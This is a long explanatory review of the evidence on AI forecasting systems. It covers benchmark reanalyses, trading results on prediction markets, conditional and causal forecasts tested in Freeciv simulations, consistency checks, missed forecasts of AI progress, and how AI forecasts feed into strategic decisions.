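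Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, so the outcomes could not have leaked. They hid the prices and blocked the main prediction-market sites, although a news article could still have quoted the odds. On the 64 markets that closed within the following days, the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

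### Two reanalyses of ForecastBench

Vaticinus Research, which develops its own forecasting systems, applied its measure to about 371,000 market forecasts by the models that ForecastBench runs itself. The forecasts came from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. On average, a model improved on the price by 0.0012, or about a tenth of a head-to-head point. Newer models did no better than older ones.

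The superforecasters' average gain was 0.091. To check that they hadn't had easier questions, Vaticinus Research scored both groups on the same 56 questions. The superforecasters gained 0.084 and the models lost 0.003. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.004 to 0.177, so the superforecasters probably added more than the models, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

In the same data, copying the market price improves a model's score without adding information. ForecastBench ran 17 models in its July 2024 round both with and without the price in the prompt. Seeing the price improved every model's Brier score, typically by 0.033, but the models' average gain over the price stayed close to zero (0.0008 without the price in the prompt and 0.0028 with it).

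The title of the Vaticinus paper is broader than its evidence. ForecastBench's own models can't search the web for themselves, and a model that hasn't read today's news is unlikely to have information that traders lack. Outside teams' research systems did somewhat better, but their average gain of 0.0040 falls to about zero if their best round is excluded. The paper therefore doesn't contradict the AIA result.

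Dominus, a forum author, published the other reanalysis in August 2026. It compared the Brier score of each of 527 entries with that of the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the price that entrants saw ten days earlier. The earlier price scored 0.084 on average and the later one 0.077. An entrant who copied the earlier price exactly would therefore have been about 0.008 behind, and some of the 442 may have done no worse than that.

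### Do superforecasters beat the price?

The two reanalyses seem to disagree about the superforecasters. Vaticinus Research reports that their median forecast beat the price comfortably, while Dominus writes that no entry demonstrably did. But both have the superforecasters ahead, on nearly the same number of questions from the same round:

| | Vaticinus Research | Dominus |
|---|---|---|
| Market questions | 56 | 57 |
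| Superforecasters' Brier score | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Price's Brier score | 0.131 | 0.100 |
| Superforecasters' lead | 0.044 | 0.017 |

Most of the difference is in the price's score, and one additional question can't explain it. The price's squared errors total about 7.3 over 56 questions in one analysis and 5.7 over 57 in the other, but adding a question can't lower the total. The two analyses must have used different prices or somewhat different questions.

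The difference in prices is more likely the reason. Vaticinus Research apparently used the price ForecastBench supplied, while Dominus used the one from the due date, July 21, 2024. In the ten days between those prices, someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump and, on the last day, Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. These events might explain why the older price did so much worse than it usually does. The superforecasters could follow most of that news, so the due-date price is the fairer comparison.

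The other source of disagreement is the correction for 527 tests. Without it, the superforecasters' lead of 0.017 has a p-value of 0.017 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.035. The lead stops being significant only if you treat the superforecasters as one of 527 candidates. That correction is right for someone searching the leaderboard for a winner, but ForecastBench had chosen superforecasters as its human benchmark before anyone knew how they would do.

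So the superforecasters probably did beat the market in that round, but by less than the Vaticinus figures suggest. One round with fewer than 60 resolved market questions, some of them about related events, doesn't show how often they would beat it again.

### Trading profits

Trading profit is an imperfect measure of accuracy, though it looks like a more direct test because a trader who holds a share until the market resolves makes money only by disagreeing with the price and being right. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 62% chance for an event priced at 60%. If the cheapest share on sale costs 63 cents, buying it loses a cent on average, even though the model was more accurate than the market. A model can also be less accurate than the price on 95 of 100 markets and still make money, if it can tell which five to trade.

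*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed past markets and found that better rules for choosing markets, sizing bets and limiting risk improved trading results without any change to the forecasts. The sample was modest, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

When models trade real money without much help, they tend to lose it. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. The models could trade only a fixed list of markets, on subjects such as weather, cryptocurrency and share indexes, and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes.

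On Polymarket, where the same models could choose their own markets, they lost an average of only 1.1% in a month. Choosing better markets may have helped, but the models also traded much less there, and one made no trades. A test version of Grok 4.20 had the highest win rate, 71% of its settled bets, but still lost 1.9% of its money. A trader can win most bets and still lose money because shares bought at 80 cents, for example, have to win 80% of the time to break even.

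Trading costs explain part of these losses. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between buying and selling prices is often two to five cents, so a share bought for 50 cents may sell for only 48 a moment later. Arora and Malpani (2026) also found, using replays of Kalshi markets in *PredictionMarketBench*, that trading without regard to fees can lose money.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated small bets by seven models on about 5,100 Polymarket markets in February 2026, using the actual offers to buy and sell. The models saw the prices and recent news, and could skip any market. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash returned 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash returned 6.2%, while the other five lost between 9% and 25%.

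Neither profit is good evidence of skill. A few winning bets on unlikely events, some returning more than ten times the stake, contributed a lot to the profits, so returns varied widely from trade to trade. MiMo's average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations above zero. Even if it had made 5,100 independent trades, that average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero, and Gemini's would be about 0.7. Three of the losing models averaged around 0.2 standard deviations below zero, which is far too consistent to be bad luck.

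The profits also shrank as the bets grew. At $10 a bet, a model could usually buy at the best available price, but at $1,000 it used up the cheap offers and had to pay more for the rest. Cheng and colleagues didn't calculate Brier scores, so their results don't show whether the profitable models were more accurate than the market.

Some private traders report far larger gains. One founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that the company's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their system was beating the stock market by 25%.

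Luck could easily explain the second claim but not the first. At fair odds, no betting strategy has more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because the average result can't be higher than $35. Fees reduce the chance further. If the account is accurate and leaves out no further deposits, the system almost certainly had some advantage, unless tens of thousands of people tried something similar. Founders whose bots lose money rarely publicize it, so these accounts can't show how well AI traders do on average.

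The advantage seems to have been limited. The founder said the system could not do it again because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Astral Codex Ten adds that an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes worth only a few thousand dollars each, while a person would need hours for each market.

A model can profit from speed even if it has no information beyond what a settled price reflects. If news breaks at noon and a bot buys at 60 cents before the price reaches 90 cents at 12:30, it makes 30 cents a share. By that evening, the market price already reflects the same information.

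## Does this skill carry over to the questions that strategy depends on?

The best automated forecasters now come close to expert humans on tournament questions, according to the summer 2026 results Wilson reported. Those questions are precisely worded and usually resolve within a few months. But a government considering sanctions needs to know what they would do over several years, compared with doing nothing, in conditions that may have no close precedent.

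There is much less evidence about questions like these, and most of it is unfavorable to models. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert human forecasters found that leading systems went wrong mainly in judging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would follow through on their plans. Either mistake could easily ruin a forecast of how another country would respond to sanctions.

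### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event given that another happens, written $P(B \mid A)$. An example is the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election.

Conditional forecasts are hard to test because they can be scored only when the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, a tester needs ten questions on average to get one score. Prediction markets have mostly avoided these questions, partly because a market has to refund all bets when the condition fails. A model can answer any number of them, and several forecasting companies already sell this as a feature.

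The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025. According to Alexander, who heard about the test from people at the institute, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and didn't seem to fully understand the concept. Alexander gives no scores and doesn't describe the design, so it's hard to judge how serious the weakness was. The experts expected models to improve gradually. They thought models in November 2026 were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how models compared with an average smart person. The institute plans a new test that should measure this better within a few months.

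An older result does come with numbers. In ForecastBench's 2024 round, some questions combined two events, for example by asking whether both would happen. A forecaster who answers such a question well is implicitly making a conditional forecast:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Karger and colleagues found that models were significantly worse at these questions. With them included, GPT-4o, the best model, scored 0.130, the general public 0.096 and superforecasters 0.076 (lower is better). The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4o was 0.054, about twice as large as the gap between superforecasters and the best model on the standard questions.

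Nobody had asked the human forecasters about the combinations, so the researchers multiplied their separate forecasts as if the two events were unrelated. This probably made the human scores worse, yet they still beat those of GPT-4o, which could have considered how the events were connected. But GPT-4o is long out of date, and a weakness in forecasting combinations of events isn't quite the same as a weakness in forecasting one event given another.

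### Why a good conditional forecast can be bad advice

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not help with a decision. Alexander gives the example of someone in 2025 who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would hurt the economy, and asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win. But a bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and continue into 2027.

Here is an invented version in which the election has no effect on the economy at all:

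| | Economy already bad in 2026 | Economy good in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the Democrats win | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins | 70% | 20% |

The Democrats win mostly when the economy is already bad, so the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if they win and 33% if they lose. Both forecasts are exactly right, but a voter would be completely wrong to read the 20-point gap as the effect of voting Democratic.

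A *causal forecast* is the probability of $B$ if someone brings about $A$ without changing the background situation. Researchers write this as $P(B \mid \operatorname{do}(A))$. If $z$ stands for the possible background situations, and they include everything that influences both $A$ and $B$, then:

$$P(B \mid \operatorname{do}(A)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(B \mid A, z)$$

In the example this gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, whichever party wins, so the apparent effect disappears.

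The institute's experts suggested to Alexander that AI could make such calculations practical. Ten background factors, each present or absent, produce 1,024 combinations. That is too many to ask people to forecast, but a model could forecast them all with more computing. At least one company tries something similar, although no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if the list of factors leaves out an important common cause, and forecasts for very unusual combinations may be unreliable.

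FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* has a real example of the same problem. A FutureSearch employee asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause a disaster with over $1 billion in damages. The answer was about 62% if Congress passed a pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. Claude put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, explaining that the political system was very unlikely to adopt one so quickly without a major shock. That shock would account for both the pause and the damages, so the gap between the two forecasts doesn't mean a pause would make a disaster likelier.

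FutureSearch's remedy is to tell the model to imagine that it is in the room with the person deciding, and to forecast the outcome under each option separately. The company says this works under four conditions:

- One specific person makes the decision.
- That person supplies the relevant context.
- The decision is soon.
- It is hard to reverse.

These conditions help because the forecaster can then infer little about the rest of the world from the choice. If a foundation shares everything it knows about a grant application, its decision to fund the project doesn't reveal any hidden facts about it. A law passed by a legislature is very different, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the AI-pause example. FutureSearch is selling the product, and its evidence that the method works comes from reading the model's reasoning, not from scored outcomes.

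### Replaying history in Freeciv

A causal forecast is normally impossible to score because history happens only once. If a country imposes sanctions, nobody sees what would have happened without them. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization* in which players build rival civilizations over hundreds of turns. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and let it continue.

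Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe how the test works:

1. The software plays a game among several computer-controlled civilizations up to turn 60.
2. The forecaster gets a report on the game so far, with tables, maps and a list of events.
3. The forecaster answers questions about later turns, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
4. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change and tell the forecaster what it was.
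5. The software plays on, and the researchers score the forecasts against what happens.

They have tried two changes so far, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. In both cases, all nine main models forecast the changed game better, on average, when they knew about the change.

The models could still be badly wrong. In a separate check on the switch to a republic, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. When the clause introduced the switch itself, the score was 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. The conditional wording evidently didn't hurt the model's forecasts, but it struggled to predict what the new government would lead to. The changed games may also have been harder to predict.

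The experiment can't yet separate conditional skill from causal skill, because the released version has no ordinary conditional questions of the kind in the election example. Each changed game also has only one outcome, which depends partly on luck. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying every starting position many times with different random numbers, to score a 30% forecast against how often the event happens.

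It is also unclear how far success in Freeciv carries over to the real world. Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast, but that the difference between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in both. Models that do well in Freeciv tend to do well on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but the correlation across 30 models is only 0.43. Freeciv's rules are also fixed and its computer players follow scripts, whereas a rival government can notice a strategy and adapt to it.

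There is no useful human comparison yet. Ten people took part in a pilot with 24 questions, and their combined forecast did no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

### Long horizons and rare events

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, and developers need the same information to choose between systems. On a ten-year question, the answer arrives long after the forecasting model is obsolete. ForecastBench held its first round in July 2024, so even its oldest forecasts are less than two and a half years old. Good Judgment points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range with plenty of data, while many longer-range questions that depend more on judgment are still open.

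Rare events give little feedback even when they resolve quickly. Suppose certain disasters each have a 1% chance, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 2%. The second predicts twice as many disasters, which could matter a great deal to an insurer or a government. But it would take about 1,600 independent questions for the difference between their Brier scores to reach two standard errors. Real disasters tend to share causes, so the number needed would be higher.

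Simulated games can supply these outcomes quickly, but the first results aren't encouraging. The nine models' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 when they forecast 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models did at the two longer ranges. They had little trouble answering questions about the report itself, so misreading it doesn't explain the errors.

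The researchers also asked the models for a low estimate of each civilization's future wealth, which the true figure should fall below only 10% of the time. For the most distant turns, the true figure fell below the estimate about half the time in one analysis. Forecasts like these would leave an adviser badly unprepared for a collapse. But the models in this experiment are at least about a year old, and nobody has published the same test with the specialized systems that now do well in tournaments.

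Another approach is to look for questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change a long-range forecast. If someone gives a distant event a 10% chance, but would raise this to 18% or lower it to 2% depending on the answer to a question that resolves in 2030, that question is very informative. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to find such questions for forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts for each one. The average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). This measures how much those eight people expected to change their minds, but doesn't show that their original or revised forecasts were accurate.

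A strategic forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. If an adviser warns that a ceasefire has a 70% chance of collapsing and diplomats then save it, the forecast looks wrong even if it was right at the time. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list this feedback as an unsolved problem, along with keeping forecasts calibrated when conditions differ from those in the training data.

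### Checking forecasts against one another

When the outcome is years away, testers can at least check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent. If a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast must be wrong.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) automated such tests. To check conditional forecasts, for example, you can ask for $P(A)$, $P(B \mid A)$ and $P(A \text{ and } B)$ separately. If the first two answers are 40% and 50%, the third should be 20%. A language model picked pairs of questions that someone might reasonably want to combine. Trump winning the 2024 election would pair sensibly with US growth exceeding 3.5% in 2025, but not with someone breaking the deadlift record.

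Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores. For some consistency checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, though other checks predicted accuracy poorly. This is promising, but the correlation comes from questions whose outcomes were known, and it may not hold for questions about the 2030s.

Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. They also asked it related questions, such as whether the opposite would happen, or whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. Their error figures imply that the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%.

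The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all of GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the probabilities together. They compared this with simpler methods:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency between an event and its alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
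| Adjusting the probabilities by formula | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The bottom row shows that consistency isn't enough. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues hid GPT-5.1's reasoning from the trained model, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the evidence behind the forecasts rather than from making them consistent.

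An inconsistent model is a poor strategic adviser because its advice could depend on how someone phrases the question. But even a consistent model may be wrong about everything if it starts from a mistaken picture of the world. Yuan and colleagues also didn't test conditional forecasts, and all their questions resolved within months.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress matters to strategy, and most of the multi-year forecasts about it that can already be checked were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only AI company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

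The most dramatic misses were in mathematics. The seven Millennium Prize problems each carry a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved before 2026. In late 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey of 339 experts, reported a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

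OpenAI announced on September 8 that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. Superforecasters then gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that is also a Millennium problem. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

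These are some of the largest misses that Todd and Williams describe:

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solving a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | 10% (superforecasters) | Solved in November |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
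| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The exact wording matters here too. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035, but the question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The question could stay open long after the mathematics is settled if humans were involved or the journal was slow to publish.

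### Why were the forecasts too low?

The misses may be bad luck, and Alexander reports that some experts see no problem. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives twenty events a 5% chance should expect one of them to happen, and people remember that one. If AI research goes faster than expected, test scores, revenue and the number of mathematical proofs are also all likely to exceed their forecasts, so the four rows of the table are closer to one surprise than to four.

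Other forecasts were much more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they were 20 percentage points too low. The clear misses on these tests were again underestimates, but people don't underestimate everything about AI. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

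Some forecasters put too much weight on the past. AI progress sped up in 2024, but Todd wasn't sure the faster trend would last and therefore placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Expecting little to change is usually sensible, which is why Metaculus's bot prompt includes a reminder to do so, but it works badly for a technology improving exponentially.

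Lack of technical knowledge is probably also part of the explanation, since AI experts did better than superforecasters. It can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers whose median forecast was 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences. Todd knew the field well but gave only a 7% chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, partly out of doubt that success on hard problems with known answers would lead to new mathematical ideas.

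Alexander writes that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about possible advances in AI research. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, which is close to guessing. The evidence contained useful clues that GPT-4o did not use, but the model dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show how well current systems would do.

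The people with the best record on AI capabilities mostly extended trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme. This suggests that AI capabilities are fairly predictable with the right method, but it is less encouraging for strategy in general. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed earlier predictions by one of that scenario's authors and found that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects politics and the economy to increasingly affect how AI develops, and in those areas trend lines often don't exist or point the wrong way.

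## What would reliable early forecasts change about automated strategic advice?

Forecasting is only one part of giving advice. Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a factory that will make money only if parliament ratifies a trade deal. An automated adviser would have to take about six steps, and accurate forecasts help with some much more than others:

| Step | For the company | What accurate forecasts add |
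|---|---|---|
| List the options | Build now, build later, build elsewhere or don't build | Nothing directly |
| Choose the questions that separate them | Will parliament ratify the deal by June? | A little, by showing which answers would change the decision |
| Forecast the answers | 30% or 70% | The most |
| Weigh the outcomes | Is a likely profit worth the risk of layoffs? | Nothing |
| Recommend an option | Build if the deal is likely enough | Only as much as the earlier steps allow |
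| Update | Repeat the forecast as negotiations go on | A lot, because repeating it is cheap |

An accurate forecast is little help if it answers the wrong question. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who advises decision makers about the future, cites an example from the columnist Matt Levine. During the bidding war for Warner, people could bet on which company would win, but a large shareholder such as BlackRock needed to know how the deal would affect the share price and the rest of the industry. Hatch, of Good Judgment, also argues that a forecast is only as good as its question, and that no leaderboard measures how well anyone writes questions. Both writers earn part of their living from the steps that forecasting leaves out, but their point seems right.

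Models might learn to help with those steps too. *Design sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a tool for people with vague questions, such as how good British AI will be in two years. It would draft several precise versions, forecast each one and explain how the answers might differ from what the person meant. Another tool would simulate hundreds of possible futures for each option. Forethought concedes that nobody could check scenarios for 2030 until 2030. Tournament results don't show how well models would do either job.

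### What an early forecast is worth

Suppose the factory costs 40 and pays 100 if parliament ratifies the deal, and nothing otherwise. The chance of ratification is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the company considers the two cases equally likely. Building without a forecast then earns an average of:

$$0.5 \times 100 - 40 = 10$$

If an early forecast distinguishes the two cases, the company can build only when the chance is 0.7. Half the time it earns an average of 30, and otherwise it earns nothing:

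$$0.5 \times (0.7 \times 100 - 40) = 15$$

The forecast is therefore worth 5, all of it from avoiding the bad case, where building loses an average of 10.

Now suppose the company waits for a crowd that distinguishes the cases equally well, and a competitor opens a factory in the meantime. If the payoff falls to 80, the average result is:

$$0.5 \times (0.7 \times 80 - 40) = 8$$

Waiting is worse than building at once with no forecast. But a mature crowd may know much more than anyone did at the start. If party leaders have announced their positions by then, the crowd might separate cases with a 0.9 chance from cases with a 0.1 chance. Waiting then earns 16, slightly more than acting on the early forecast. The two options earn the same amount when the crowd's high forecast is 0.875 and its low one is 0.125.

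The company can also use both the early forecast and the crowd's later one. If the early forecast is 0.7, it should build now and earn 30, since waiting would earn an average of only 24. If the early forecast is 0.3, it should wait, because there is a one-in-four chance that the crowd's forecast will later rise to 0.9, and building will then still earn 32.

| What the company does | Average result |
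|---|---|
| Builds without a forecast | 10 |
| Acts on the early forecast | 15 |
| Waits for an equally informative crowd | 8 |
| Waits for a more informative crowd | 16 |
| Builds at once if the early forecast is high, otherwise waits for the more informative crowd | 19 |

An early forecast can help a company decide whether to wait for a crowd's forecast, even if the crowd's will be much more accurate.

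An imperfect early forecast can still be useful, but only if it changes the decision. Building is worthwhile at the original payoff if the chance of ratification is above 0.4. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, the average result is 13. If it is right only 75% of the time, the chance of ratification after a pessimistic forecast is exactly 0.4, so the company gains nothing by following it.

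Errors near the threshold also matter more than others. A forecaster who says 0.55 when the chance is 0.7 does no harm here, because the company builds anyway, but one who says 0.45 when the chance is 0.3 leads the company to build a factory it should have skipped. Both errors are 15 points and raise the expected Brier score by the same amount.

The example assumes that the factory won't affect the vote. If it might, the company needs a forecast for each option, and models have been weaker at such conditional questions.

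### Questions that no crowd will take up

Most decisions will never have a crowd forecast to wait for. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and gave a 7% chance after five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the ambiguous wording.

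The close agreement doesn't show that any of them is right. Alexander's main point, though, is that having a team of superforecasters research such a question could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, so only a few institutions do it, for their most important questions. If the amounts in the factory example are in thousands of dollars, the early forecast is worth $5,000, which is far more than an $8 query costs but less than a human team could cost.

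Even cheap forecasts help only if people use them. Alexander doubts that politicians and the public will, since people already ignore AI models that could correct their mistakes. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* adds that the British prime minister's office set up a forecasting operation and later disbanded it.

### How much better than people could forecasts get?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that chance causes much of the remaining error, and that people are already close to the best accuracy it allows.

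In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans. He tries to estimate the possible gain from three analogies, including chess. If good human forecasters left a market at 50% and the event happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the analogy. These figures are very rough, and Alexander admits that some of the calculations relied on AI.

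Even the smallest gain could matter. A forecaster would average 54% by splitting such questions evenly between those with a 64% chance and those with a 36% chance. In the factory example, that would raise the average result from 10 to 12, because 36% is below the threshold for building.

Daniel Reeves is more doubtful. He coauthored a 2010 study which found that prediction markets on sports and film revenues were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so sport is a poor guide to geopolitics. On Metaculus, the Pros' Brier score is about 0.13 better than a constant forecast of 50%, while the markets' advantage in the sports data was only about 0.04. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that Alexander extrapolates recent progress too readily.

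An automated forecast that is only as accurate as a good human forecaster's is still valuable if it arrives weeks earlier or costs a thousandth as much, so much of the case for automated advice doesn't depend on models being more accurate than people.

### Do people forecast better with AI?

Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI. In an early experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. Those with a stronger model were 24–28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that didn't give numerical forecasts.

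The stronger model improved people's forecasts even when it was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Excluding one unusual question, the model designed to give good advice improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. With only six questions, a single one can change the result a lot. The main comparison also doesn't show whether people with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

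Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, did make that comparison, in a pilot with 30 live Polymarket questions. Ming sorted the people who had AI help by how they used it:

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
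| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

Across all 42 people with AI help, the average score works out to about 0.136, which is only slightly better than the score of people without AI and much worse than that of the models alone. Ming writes that the best group matched or exceeded the market, but the group's score was slightly worse than the market's. People who used the model to check a guess scored worse than they would have by always answering 50%, perhaps because the model's explanations made them more confident in a bad guess.

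The groups are small, and Ming defined them after watching how people worked. The nine best forecasters also scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, so the pilot can't show that other people would improve by copying their method.

Combining human and AI forecasts helped less in a test closer to business strategy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) paired up 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, and asked language models and 346 managers which project in each pair would raise more. The best model ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the strongest human forecaster. Combining human and AI judgments did no better than the best model.

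Nobody knew in advance which model would be best, so a company couldn't have been sure of choosing it. Thirty projects are also too few to rank the leading models reliably. Still, the gap between the models and the managers was large. Csaszar and colleagues warn that people who review the work of a much better forecaster can make the forecast worse. They suggest that people contribute more by framing the question and gathering information before the forecast, and by acting on it afterwards.

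When can someone safely benefit from a model whose accuracy is uncertain? Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, derive a condition for this. Let $\delta$ be the weakest relationship (covariance) that the person thinks possible between the model's forecasts and the truth, and $\gamma$ the strongest possible relationship between the model's errors and the person's. If $h$ is the person's forecast and $\theta$ the truth, there is a way of using the model that is sure to help on average only if:

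$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(h \mid \theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(h)}$$

The fraction is the share of variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. A careless forecaster with a share of 60% can tolerate three times as much overlap between their errors and the model's as a careful one with a share of 20%. Careful forecasters therefore need a model that makes different mistakes from theirs.

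Byun and Wilder also looked for such differences in real forecasts. On ForecastBench, they report a correlation of 0.96 between human and model errors, but both scored much worse there than if they had always answered 50%, so the data or the way they used it may be flawed. In forecasts of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to −0.34 and made the combined forecast slightly more accurate.

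Involving people in forecasting has benefits besides accuracy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, compares automated forecasting to having a chatbot write an essay, which deprives the writer of the thinking involved in drafting it. Planning exercises also bring experts and decision makers together, and Harford cites research in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization. A company could keep some of these benefits by having its managers write down their own forecasts before they see the model's.

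### When many users share the same errors

Suppose 100 companies use advisers that each misjudge 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, about ten companies make a mistake at any one time. If all 100 face the same question and use the same model, they are all wrong one time in ten and all right the rest of the time. The average accuracy is the same, but a hundred simultaneous failures could do much more damage to an economy than the same number spread out over time.

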